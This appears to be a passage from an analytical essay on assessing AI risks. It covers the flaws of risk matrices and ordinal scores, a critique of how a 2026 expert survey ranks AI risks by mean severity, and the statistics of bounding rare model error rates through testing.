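Take the same two-by-two matrix and suppose that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus consequence. To make this concrete, let a consequence of 1 stand for a loss of $100 million and consider three invented AI hazards, counting a value of 0.5 or less as low:

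| Hazard | Likelihood in the year | Consequence | Rating | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misquotes prices | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 | $3.5 million |
| A coding assistant corrupts customer records | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 | $14.1 million |
| A model misleads grid operators | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 | $3.5 million |

The corrupted records have four times the expected loss of either of the other hazards and get the lowest rating.

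Whenever the matrix gives two hazards on this line different ratings, it puts them in the wrong order. If c is the consequence, the product of likelihood and consequence is c × (0.75 − c). This product peaks at 0.141 when c is 0.375 and falls on both sides, reaching 0.125 at the borders of the low cell, where c is 0.25 or 0.5. Every risk rated low therefore has a product of at least 0.125, and every risk rated medium has a product below 0.125. No risk on the line reaches the high cell. If hazards are spread evenly along the line and the user tosses a coin to settle ties, the final order is right for 28% of pairs, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

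The reversal happens because hazards that are moderate on both scales fall just under both dividing lines, while those with a larger gap between likelihood and consequence exceed one of them. A negative relationship alone is not enough to cause this. If likelihood were 1.25 minus consequence, the line would run through the high cell instead of the low one, and the matrix would order every pair of differently rated hazards correctly.

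An operator might well reject expected loss as the standard, as Kaplan and Garrick do, and want the grid failure ranked above the corrupted records even though its expected loss is smaller. But the matrix also ranks the misquoted prices above the corrupted records, and hardly anyone's attitude to catastrophe would justify that, because the misquoted prices are less harmful both on average and at worst.

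AI hazards are likely to follow the negative pattern, in which more severe events are less likely, for the same reason as many other hazards. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management has made events with serious consequences rarer. A developer would fix or withdraw a model that often gave dangerous instructions, but would keep selling one that often got dates wrong. Operators also put more checks around a control room than around a customer service chatbot. The remaining hazards are mostly either common and mild or rare and severe. However, a more capable model could make a cyberattack both more likely and more damaging, so a company should check how likelihood and severity are related across its own hazards before relying on the matrix's colours.

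### Why multiplying scores is not multiplying quantities

Scores from 1 to 5, like school grades, form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not the distance between steps. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but that the operation looks reasonable once the words become 3 and 1. The numbers are only labels for the words. Aviation guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority has the same problem. According to an article from Wolters Kluwer, its scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. Nothing in the scale supports "twice".

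Multiplied scores can also reverse the order. In the drilling example that Thomas and colleagues analyse, three things can follow when a well loses fluid. The losses here are the midpoints they used, and multiplying each by its probability gives the last column:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
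| Well control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

The scores rank the blowout last, but expected loss ranks it first. The gap between the other two outcomes is too small to mean much. The $50 million is an assumption because the top band has no upper limit, but any blowout that costs more than $25 million has the largest expected loss of the three, and Macondo cost about 2,000 times that.

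The order can even depend on whether 1 stands for the best or the worst band on each scale. In five of the 30 oil industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 1 is the worst. With that numbering, the fluid losses score 2 × 3 = 6, the well control problem 4 × 2 = 8 and the blowout 5 × 1 = 5. A low score now means a high priority, so the blowout moves from last place to first, although the estimates are the same.

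With six bands, reversing the numbering turns a score of a into 7 − a, so the product a × b becomes (7 − a) × (7 − b), which equals 49 − 7(a + b) + ab. If two risks have the same total a + b, the one with the larger product before the change also has the larger product after it, but a larger product now means a lower priority, so the two always swap places. The blowout (2 + 6) and the well control problem (3 + 5) are such a pair. Upward numbering gives priority to risks that are middling on both scales, while downward numbering gives priority to those that are high on one scale and low on the other. For a company with both common mild hazards and rare severe ones, an arbitrary choice of numbering could decide which it deals with first.

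Multiplying band numbers is even less suitable when the bands are logarithmic, with each step ten times the last. Suppose likelihood and consequence each have five such bands. A rare catastrophe in likelihood band 1 and consequence band 5 scores 5, while a middling risk in band 3 on both scales scores 9. But the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely and a hundred times worse, so the expected losses are about the same. Five-point scales are common, and a 2026 expert ranking of AI risks used one, so this mistake is easy to make.

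Adding the scores instead of multiplying them solves this problem. The International Maritime Organization's matrix adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the Ministry of Defence explains that the total can represent the logarithm of the risk. Krisper objects that ordinal scales don't support addition either. That is true of scales made only of words, but the objection seems too strict when each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Scores on such a scale are rounded logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

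Adding scores without such a basis is no better than multiplying them. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reprints a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6 without giving a reason. Wall calls the result a product, but the printed scores are weighted sums. An almost certain but negligible event scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, and a catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. Equal weights would reverse the order, giving 3.0 and 2.5.

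### What happens with real hazards

Cox's proofs show that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order, but not how often this happens. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the negative correlation problem on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each infection was, and gave each a severity score from 10 to 100,000 based on criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, close to the strongest possible negative correlation of −1, so the conditions for Cox's reversal were met.

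The matrix ordered risks better than Cox's example would suggest, since its medium risks had larger products than its low ones. Epstein-Barr virus, for instance, was rated medium with a product of 90, while TT virus was rated low with a product of 3. But range compression was severe, because products in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

The researchers found a reversal only after generating four more hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these landed in the medium category with products of 0.21 and 0.50, well below the product for the TT virus, which was in the low category. The test therefore confirms that a reversal is possible with realistic numbers, but it is weak evidence that reversals are common. Whether a matrix's order is wrong can also depend on the severity scale, which somebody had to make up. The products make Epstein-Barr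 virus 900 times as great a risk as HIV, because HIV is much rarer in the data and its severity is set at only a thousand times that of Epstein-Barr. Someone who thought HIV a million times worse than Epstein-Barr would rank HIV as the greater risk.

For the broader oil industry survey, Thomas and colleagues searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and selected 30 that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, the layout allowed a yellow risk to have a larger expected loss than the red ones.

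The survey also found problems with how people fill in a matrix. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of the likelihood scores avoided both ends of the scale, which leaves even less separation between different risks. Papers also defined the same word differently, with "frequent" meaning more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Providing a definition may not be enough to prevent confusion. In an experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, the instructions said that "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, but participants' interpretations still ranged from 43% to 99%.

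The survey is convincing about the design of the matrices, but it did not track the decisions companies made with them, and an engineer who sees "blowout" in a yellow cell may well ignore the colour. Thomas and colleagues know of no published study showing that matrices improve risk management, but they also did not measure how much money or how many lives have been lost because of the faults.

### Discussion, screening and better bands

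People who defend matrices mostly recommend them for limited uses. The Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift" to show which issues need closer analysis, and later to decide which ones senior managers should see. It warns against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, because building one can get staff to talk about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. Thomas and colleagues, who compare matrices to bloodletting, concede that any method that starts a discussion of the risks will help. Coarse bands would at least have made the agencies behind the 17 American assessments consider likelihood.

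Screening works best with logarithmic bands. If each band covers a factor of ten, a single cell covers a factor of 100 in expected loss, which is a wide range but limits the error. When the added scores of two risks differ by two or more, the risk with the higher score is always larger. When they differ by one, the order can be wrong, but the risk with the lower score can be at most ten times larger than the other. A utility could safely use such a matrix to separate a $1,000 risk from a $1 million risk, but not to choose between two risks of about $50,000.

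This guarantee fails wherever a band has no limit. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as "frequent", and the ten-pound leak would get the higher rating because each leak is larger. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The same mistake could easily occur with an AI model that answers 100,000 questions a day, because a harm that occurs daily and one that occurs every minute could share the top band. Adding bands at the ends of the scale helps with frequencies, but nobody knows where the last consequence band should stop for the worst AI outcomes.

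Design rules can remove some other faults. Cox's colouring keeps red and green cells apart. A scheme for drinking water safety in Alberta, Canada, fixes the scores in advance and uses their product to decide where each risk goes on the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids results that are worse than random, provided that the scores are valid. But a company with real figures for likelihood and consequence could multiply them and skip the matrix. Krisper would replace matrices with ranges of values, simulations and exceedance curves.

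In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson proposes a different repair, which would replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls and rate whole hazards instead of single failures. She argues that nobody can estimate likelihood accurately for new systems with a lot of software. For example, the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It based that rating on backup hardware and careful software development, neither of which helps if the software's requirements are wrong. Leveson's alternative method, STPA, looks for unsafe interactions between people, software and equipment, and it revealed realistic ways for such losses to happen.

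Her evidence comes from a few defence projects, and she calls it anecdotal. The proposal would still suit many AI hazards, because an operator can check whether a second person reviews the model's advice even if nobody knows how often the advice is wrong. But the resulting matrix would no longer rank risks by expected loss, because strong controls around a very common error can let through more harm than weak controls around a rare one.

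Splitting one risk into several entries can lower its score, whatever bands or colours the matrix uses. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". The utility's local outage has a likelihood of 2%, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6 under the drilling bands. If the engineers list four separate causes with a likelihood of 0.5% each, every entry scores 1 × 3 = 3. The total risk is the same, but it now looks like four minor problems. A developer could do this by listing the risk of a cyberattack separately for each type of target. The expected losses of separate entries can be added back together, but there is no rule for how many greens make a yellow. The ministry also warns that experts who know the matrix's layout may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers.

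Cox's last objection would apply even if a matrix put every risk in the right order. A matrix shows how large each risk is, but how to spend a budget also depends on the cost of reducing each one. Suppose a utility has a red risk with an expected loss of $250,000 a year and a yellow one with an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If $1 million of new equipment would cut the red risk by a tenth, and $5,000 of extra testing would remove the yellow one, the utility should pay for the testing first.

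## What does a five-point ranking of AI risks hide?

Users of a risk matrix must pick one cell for each hazard, even if the same hazard could cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking 272 AI experts how probable each level of harm was for 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. But its headline ranking averages the numbers assigned to the levels, which can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Three risks share first place, although the experts thought one of them was less likely to end in catastrophe than the other two.

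### Three rounds and 100 points

The survey used the Delphi method, in which researchers send a panel of experts the same questionnaire several times. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to sway the rest, and repetition lets people notice that they have misread a definition. However, the method can't supply a base rate that nobody knows.

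The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per estimate ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, has published the question. Experts had to say how likely each level of harm was over the next five years if governments and organisations took no further steps against AI risks. They spread 100 points over five levels, which the researchers had defined for ten kinds of harm. Two of the ten were:

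| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | Minor injuries at most |
| 2 Minor | $10,000–$1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 Substantial | $1–100 million | 1–99 casualties |
| 4 Severe | $100 million–$10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | More than 1 million deaths |

An expert could therefore describe a risk as probably moderate with a small chance of disaster, which a single cell of a risk matrix cannot show. Adding up the points from level 5 downwards also gives a rough exceedance curve.

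### Averaging the labels

To rank the risks, the researchers reduced each set of answers to a "mean severity" by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page that explains one of the study's charts, gives an example. If a risk has 20% of the points on negligible (1), 30% on minor (2), 30% on substantial (3), 15% on severe (4) and 5% on catastrophic (5), its mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

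This averages numbers that are only labels, as in a risk matrix, so it treats every step between levels as equally large, even though it looks like the formula for expected loss. The mean rises by 0.1 whether an expert moves 10 points from negligible to minor or from severe to catastrophic. But the first move raises the expected loss by at most $100,000, and the second raises it by at least $9 billion.

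Across the first four financial levels, each upper limit is 100 times the previous one, so the level numbers are roughly logarithms of the loss. Such scores can be added, but averaging them over possible outcomes doesn't give the expected loss. Suppose a company has an even chance of losing $10,000 or $10 billion. The average of the two logarithms corresponds to a loss of $10 million, while the expected loss is $5 billion. Averaging logarithms gives less weight to the largest losses, which matter most to anyone worried about catastrophe.

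### The same answers in dollars

Converting the answers to money shows how much the average leaves out. This is only an illustration, because the experts weren't asked for dollar losses and many of the harms have no price. Suppose every catastrophe costs $100 billion, the lowest loss that counts as one. "Dangerous capabilities" (abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm) had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, so catastrophes alone add $21.5 billion to its expected loss over five years, or $4.3 billion a year.

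The other four levels hold the remaining 78.5% of the points, which would add only about $7.9 billion even if every point stood for a loss of $10 billion. If all of those points were on severe, the mean score would be 4.2. The actual mean is 3.49, so severe can have at most about 54% of the points, and these four levels together can add no more than about $5.4 billion. The catastrophic level therefore accounts for at least 80% of the expected loss with about a fifth of the points.

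A risk with 49% of its points on severe, 51% on substantial and none on catastrophic would also score 3.49, but its expected loss could not exceed $5 billion.

The next table gives the study's five highest-scoring risks, followed by two that scored lower. The last column is for a second scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophes at $100 billion each | Chance with mitigation |
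|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | $21.5 billion | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | $21.0 billion | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | $16.6 billion | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | $18.0 billion | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | $12.8 billion | 7% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | About $17 billion | 9% |
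| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 17% | $17 billion | 12% |

Competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or states racing each other release unsafe systems, drops from a shared first place to below power centralisation. Outside the top five, misalignment (an AI system acting against human goals) has about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and the trade news site PPC Land reports the same figure for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. All three are more likely to end in catastrophe than false information, which ranks fifth because the experts put more of its remaining points on the middle levels.

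News readers could easily miss the difference between mean severity and chance of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* chose the five risks with the highest mean severity, then listed them by their chance of catastrophe. The order is right, but false information doesn't belong on a list with that headline.

The ranking in dollars is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for catastrophe runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so the difference between them could be due to which experts happened to answer. The estimate for environmental harm comes from the study's smallest group of experts. A gap of two or three percentage points is a poor reason to fund work on one of these risks over another.

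The study's data are public, and the paper shows the full distributions as curves. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe by default, which is better than the paper's ranking. Readers can also choose mean severity or the full distribution. The *Severity × Likelihood* chart is less helpful, because its "severity" axis is the mean, which already includes likelihood. Its other axis is the chance of substantial harm or worse, which counts an accident that kills one person the same as one that kills a million.

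### Half a point of mitigation

Mean severity scores can understate the effect of mitigation. Across the 24 risks, mean severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, from about 3.5 to about 3 for the highest-scoring risks. But the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. If each catastrophe cost $100 billion, that would cut the expected loss from catastrophes by $9.5 billion. The chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by less than a third for environmental harm.

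Comparing means can also lead a government to choose the wrong policy. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes against the same risk. The first moves 44 percentage points of probability from severe to substantial, which lowers the mean by 0.44 and saves at most $4.4 billion in expected losses. The second moves 9.5 points from catastrophic to severe, which lowers the mean by less than 0.1 but saves at least $8.6 billion. An official who compared the means would choose the first programme and save at most about half as much.

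The actual effect of mitigation is harder to judge. The researchers described the second scenario only briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that the chance of catastrophe can fall further for risks where it starts high. They didn't ask what any measure would cost, so the survey can't show which risks are the best value to reduce.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

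The dollar figures depend on what experts meant when they put points on level 5. MIT FutureTech told them to use the highest applicable level for a risk that could cause several kinds of harm. A $100 billion loss with no deaths therefore counts as a catastrophe, and so does "authoritarian lock-in". Axios described the 21.5% as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but the survey can't show how much of that figure involves deaths.

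The definitions also treat different harms inconsistently. At the top of the substantial level, 99 casualties are paired with a $100 million loss, or about $1 million per casualty. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths are paired with a $10 billion loss, or $10,000 per death. Nobody meant these as prices, but averaging across harms treats them that way. Saeri and colleagues warn that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, power centralisation could easily be the worst risk in the table, and valuing it at $100 billion per catastrophe would be absurd.

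Counting deaths instead of dollars also weakens the claim that the top level dominates. If each catastrophe kills a million people, a 21.5% chance means 215,000 expected deaths. A 54% chance of a severe outcome could mean 540,000, because that level extends to a million deaths. But if a typical severe outcome killed 10,000 people, the severe level would add only about 5,400 expected deaths, and catastrophes would dominate. The top level dominates in dollars partly because the financial scale has a gap.

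The gap between the severe and catastrophic levels runs from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The $21.5 billion minimum for dangerous capabilities is too high if experts counted a $50 billion loss as catastrophic, and the severe level could add far more than $5.4 billion if they counted it as severe.

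Experts also seem to have disagreed about whether to add up small losses. One wrote that even unlimited spending might not keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years, a total that adds up many scams and bad decisions. Another thought a privacy catastrophe would require data from several sectors to be linked and then exploited for a long time, which is closer to a single disaster. California's SB 53 counts only single incidents, so a regulator there could not use the survey's percentages as estimates of catastrophic risk under the law.

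The baseline for the harm is also unclear. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by a co-author of the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they would not, experts may be blaming AI for wars and frauds that would happen anyway. This seems a serious problem for broad categories such as inequality and false information, where AI is one cause among many. A policy that removed AI's contribution might then prevent only a small part of the expected loss.

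### Can the percentages be added or trusted?

The amounts in the table shouldn't be added, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps to build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so much of the expected loss from competitive dynamics may be counted again under the risks they create.

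The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the chance given to the most likely risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one figure.

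The panel may also be more worried than other experts. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to accept an invitation or volunteer. Each expert also rated the risks they specialise in, which they may have chosen because those risks alarmed them. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

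The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which matters most for expected loss. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone said 21.5%, or that a quarter of the panel said 80% and the rest said 2%. The researchers tested for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not on severity, because experts had given whole distributions instead of single ratings.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The definitions also differ, so both sets of figures could be right. One tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people, while the survey counted events that killed a million or caused a large enough loss of another kind. A 0.35% chance of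 800 million deaths is 2.8 million expected deaths, 13 times as many as a 21.5% chance of one million, but the five-point scale would put both events on level 5.

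## How likely is an error that a model has never yet made?

Surveys can provide a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened, but a company buying an AI model usually wants to know something narrower, such as how often the model will give an operator a wrong instruction. Testing seems a better source for that number than opinion, although testers who ask a million questions and find no harmful errors have learned much less than most people would assume.

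### Incident reports without a count of uses

AI incident databases can't supply a base rate, because they list reports of harm but not the number of uses. Suppose a database lists 40 cases of dangerous advice from one model and four from another. If people ask the first model a hundred times as many questions, its error rate is a tenth of the second model's. Reporting is also patchy, and journalists probably notice more of a famous model's mistakes. The American agencies that left likelihood out of their assessments could not have obtained it from these databases.

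Even with a full count of uses, people can disagree about which ones are comparable. A narrower class contains more similar cases, but fewer of them. Suppose a model makes one error in 10,000 answers overall but one in 500 on questions about electrical equipment. It has also answered 40 questions during storms, all correctly. Under the earlier assumptions (an outage costs $50 million, and one error in a hundred causes one), the grid operator's expected loss per use is $50 at the overall rate and $1,000 at the equipment rate. The storm questions are the most relevant, but 40 answers are too few to give a useful rate.

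Models also change faster than records build up. If a model makes one error in every 10,000 uses, a control room that consults it 1,000 times a year would wait ten years, on average, to see one. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times, and the record would combine results from versions that nobody uses any more.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of making a harmful error on each question, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of a single answer without such an error is 1 − p, so the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean answers, a tester can ask how large p would have to be for that record to be a surprise. The usual cut-off for a surprise is 5%:

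(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in n tests, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true error rate at about 3/n. After a million tests without an error, the rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is 30 errors a day for a model used ten million times a day. To lower the limit to one error a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without an error, equal to three days of use. A single error in the million tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 47 errors a day.

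A 95% upper bound of 3/n means that if the true error rate were above 3/n, n tests without an error would have less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who initially thought every error rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely would get nearly the same bound, and an average estimate of about 1/n.

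A test of a million questions with no errors supports at least three values of p. For the utility that consults the model 1,000 times a year, the upper bound gives an expected loss of $1,500 a year and the average estimate gives $500. The observed rate, zero, is the worst of the three to use, because it gives an expected loss of zero however bad an outage would be.

A published error rate can be based on very few errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe the errors of downloadable models are, converts its counts into errors per million queries. At the highest severity level it lists, one Mistral model has 250 errors per million and another has none. But each model answered only about 4,000 questions, so the rate of 250 comes from a single error, and by the rule of three the other model's true rate could still be 750. Comparisons at lower severity levels are much more reliable. The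 best models made about 3,000 serious errors per million and the worst made 53,000 to 63,000, which is roughly a dozen actual errors compared with more than 200.

### A million years of testing

Engineers did the same arithmetic for aircraft and power plants long before language models existed. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most frequently quoted requirement was probably the one for civil aircraft, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

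Also in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still need 114 years.

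Butler and Finelli rejected two popular ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one of the six programs they looked at, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one helps less. In one command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took nearly 12 times as much testing.

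The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two programmers can misunderstand the same problem, and no safeguard prevents this the way separate power supplies can keep one electrical fault from affecting two computers.

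IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing of software. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. Their figures keep the same one-in-a-billion requirement and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second:

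| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They gave the exception for slow systems little weight, because flight computers take in data at least ten times a second. A model that advises a utility's control room three times a day is such a system. Suppose the utility will accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year that the model's advice causes an outage. With 1,000 uses a year and one error in a hundred causing an outage, the error rate has to be below one in 100,000. Showing that it is takes 300,000 tests without an error. At ten seconds a question, a developer running 1,000 copies of the model could run these tests in under an hour.

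Someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli note. At a minute per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take an engineer 5,000 hours, which is expensive but far less than a million years. For a slow use like this one, the amount of testing is a smaller problem than whether the tests satisfy the rule of three's assumptions.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule works only if the test questions resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert the figure for one environment into a figure for another. This is harder with language models because small changes in the input can matter so much. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and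 numbers. In one problem, about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed those failures, however many other variants the model got right.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker will look for the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer, so a rate measured on ordinary questions doesn't apply to attackers.

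The rule also requires independent trials, which are easy to overcount. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model gave 9,000 answers to only 90 different prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, the rule of three would seem to put the failure rate below one in 3,000. But for users who ask other questions, the relevant number of trials is closer to 90, which gives a limit of about one in 30. Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile because a model can answer the same question differently each time, but it can't replace asking new questions.

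Errors are not independent between models either, which matters when a second model is used to check the first. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, ran eight models three times on 2,876 questions. All eight failed all three times on 461 of them, or 16%. Suppose two models each make one error in 1,000 answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together once in a million answers. If they share a tenth of their errors, both are wrong together at least once in 10,000. The $50 estimate for the grid operator assumed that 99% of errors would not lead to an outage. If the only check is another model, that 99% needs to be tested on the first model's actual mistakes.

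Finally, the system has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model can change its answers to any question, so strictly speaking, the count of clean tests goes back to zero with every new version. A developer can rerun an old test overnight, while an airline can't repeat ten years of flights that quickly. But once the developer has used the failures on that test to improve the model, a perfect score mainly shows that those particular failures are gone.

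### An exam that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Google published in November, measures how often models fail at things almost anyone can do. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions, grouped in families of four closely related ones. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

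On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit for a family of related questions only if they were consistently right across the questions and repeated tries. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. But a company that hands a routine task to a model will run it many times with small variations. It might expect trouble with about three tasks in a hundred based on the single-try score, when the stricter score implies about 14.

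The same five models solved every family at least once. They would therefore have received full marks on a test of what a model *can* do, which is the basis for the limits in most AI companies' safety frameworks. Such a test is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can try again until the model succeeds, but it is of little use to an operator who needs the right answer the first time.

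These scores aren't base rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The exam is more useful for showing where models make errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. A utility that wants a model to read wiring diagrams should not assume that the model's error rate on text will apply.

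### Looking for rare errors on purpose

Testers who choose questions at random waste most of their effort on ones that the model gets right. With importance sampling, a standard statistical method, they ask more of the difficult questions and then correct for how often those questions occur in real use. Suppose a model makes mistakes only on questions about two simultaneous equipment faults, and only one real question in 1,000 is of this kind. A random sample of 10,000 questions would include about ten of them, probably too few to produce even one error. A tester could instead make half of the 10,000 questions about double faults. If the model gets 50 of those 5,000 wrong, its error rate on double faults is about 1%. Double faults make up a thousandth of real use, so the overall error rate is about 1% of 1/1,000, or one in 100,000.

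The tester in this example already knew where to look. Kim and colleagues used a program to search for failures, starting with random variants of a maths problem and shifting towards the values that had caused failures. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million runs with random testing. The guided search matched random testing's precision with up to 156 times fewer runs, though the gain was often much smaller. It also found differences that ordinary tests miss. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, so the expected loss from the second would be 2.4 times as high.

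The method has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse. It therefore offers little help with an error that a model has never made. They also tested only small models on school maths, where a program can check every answer.

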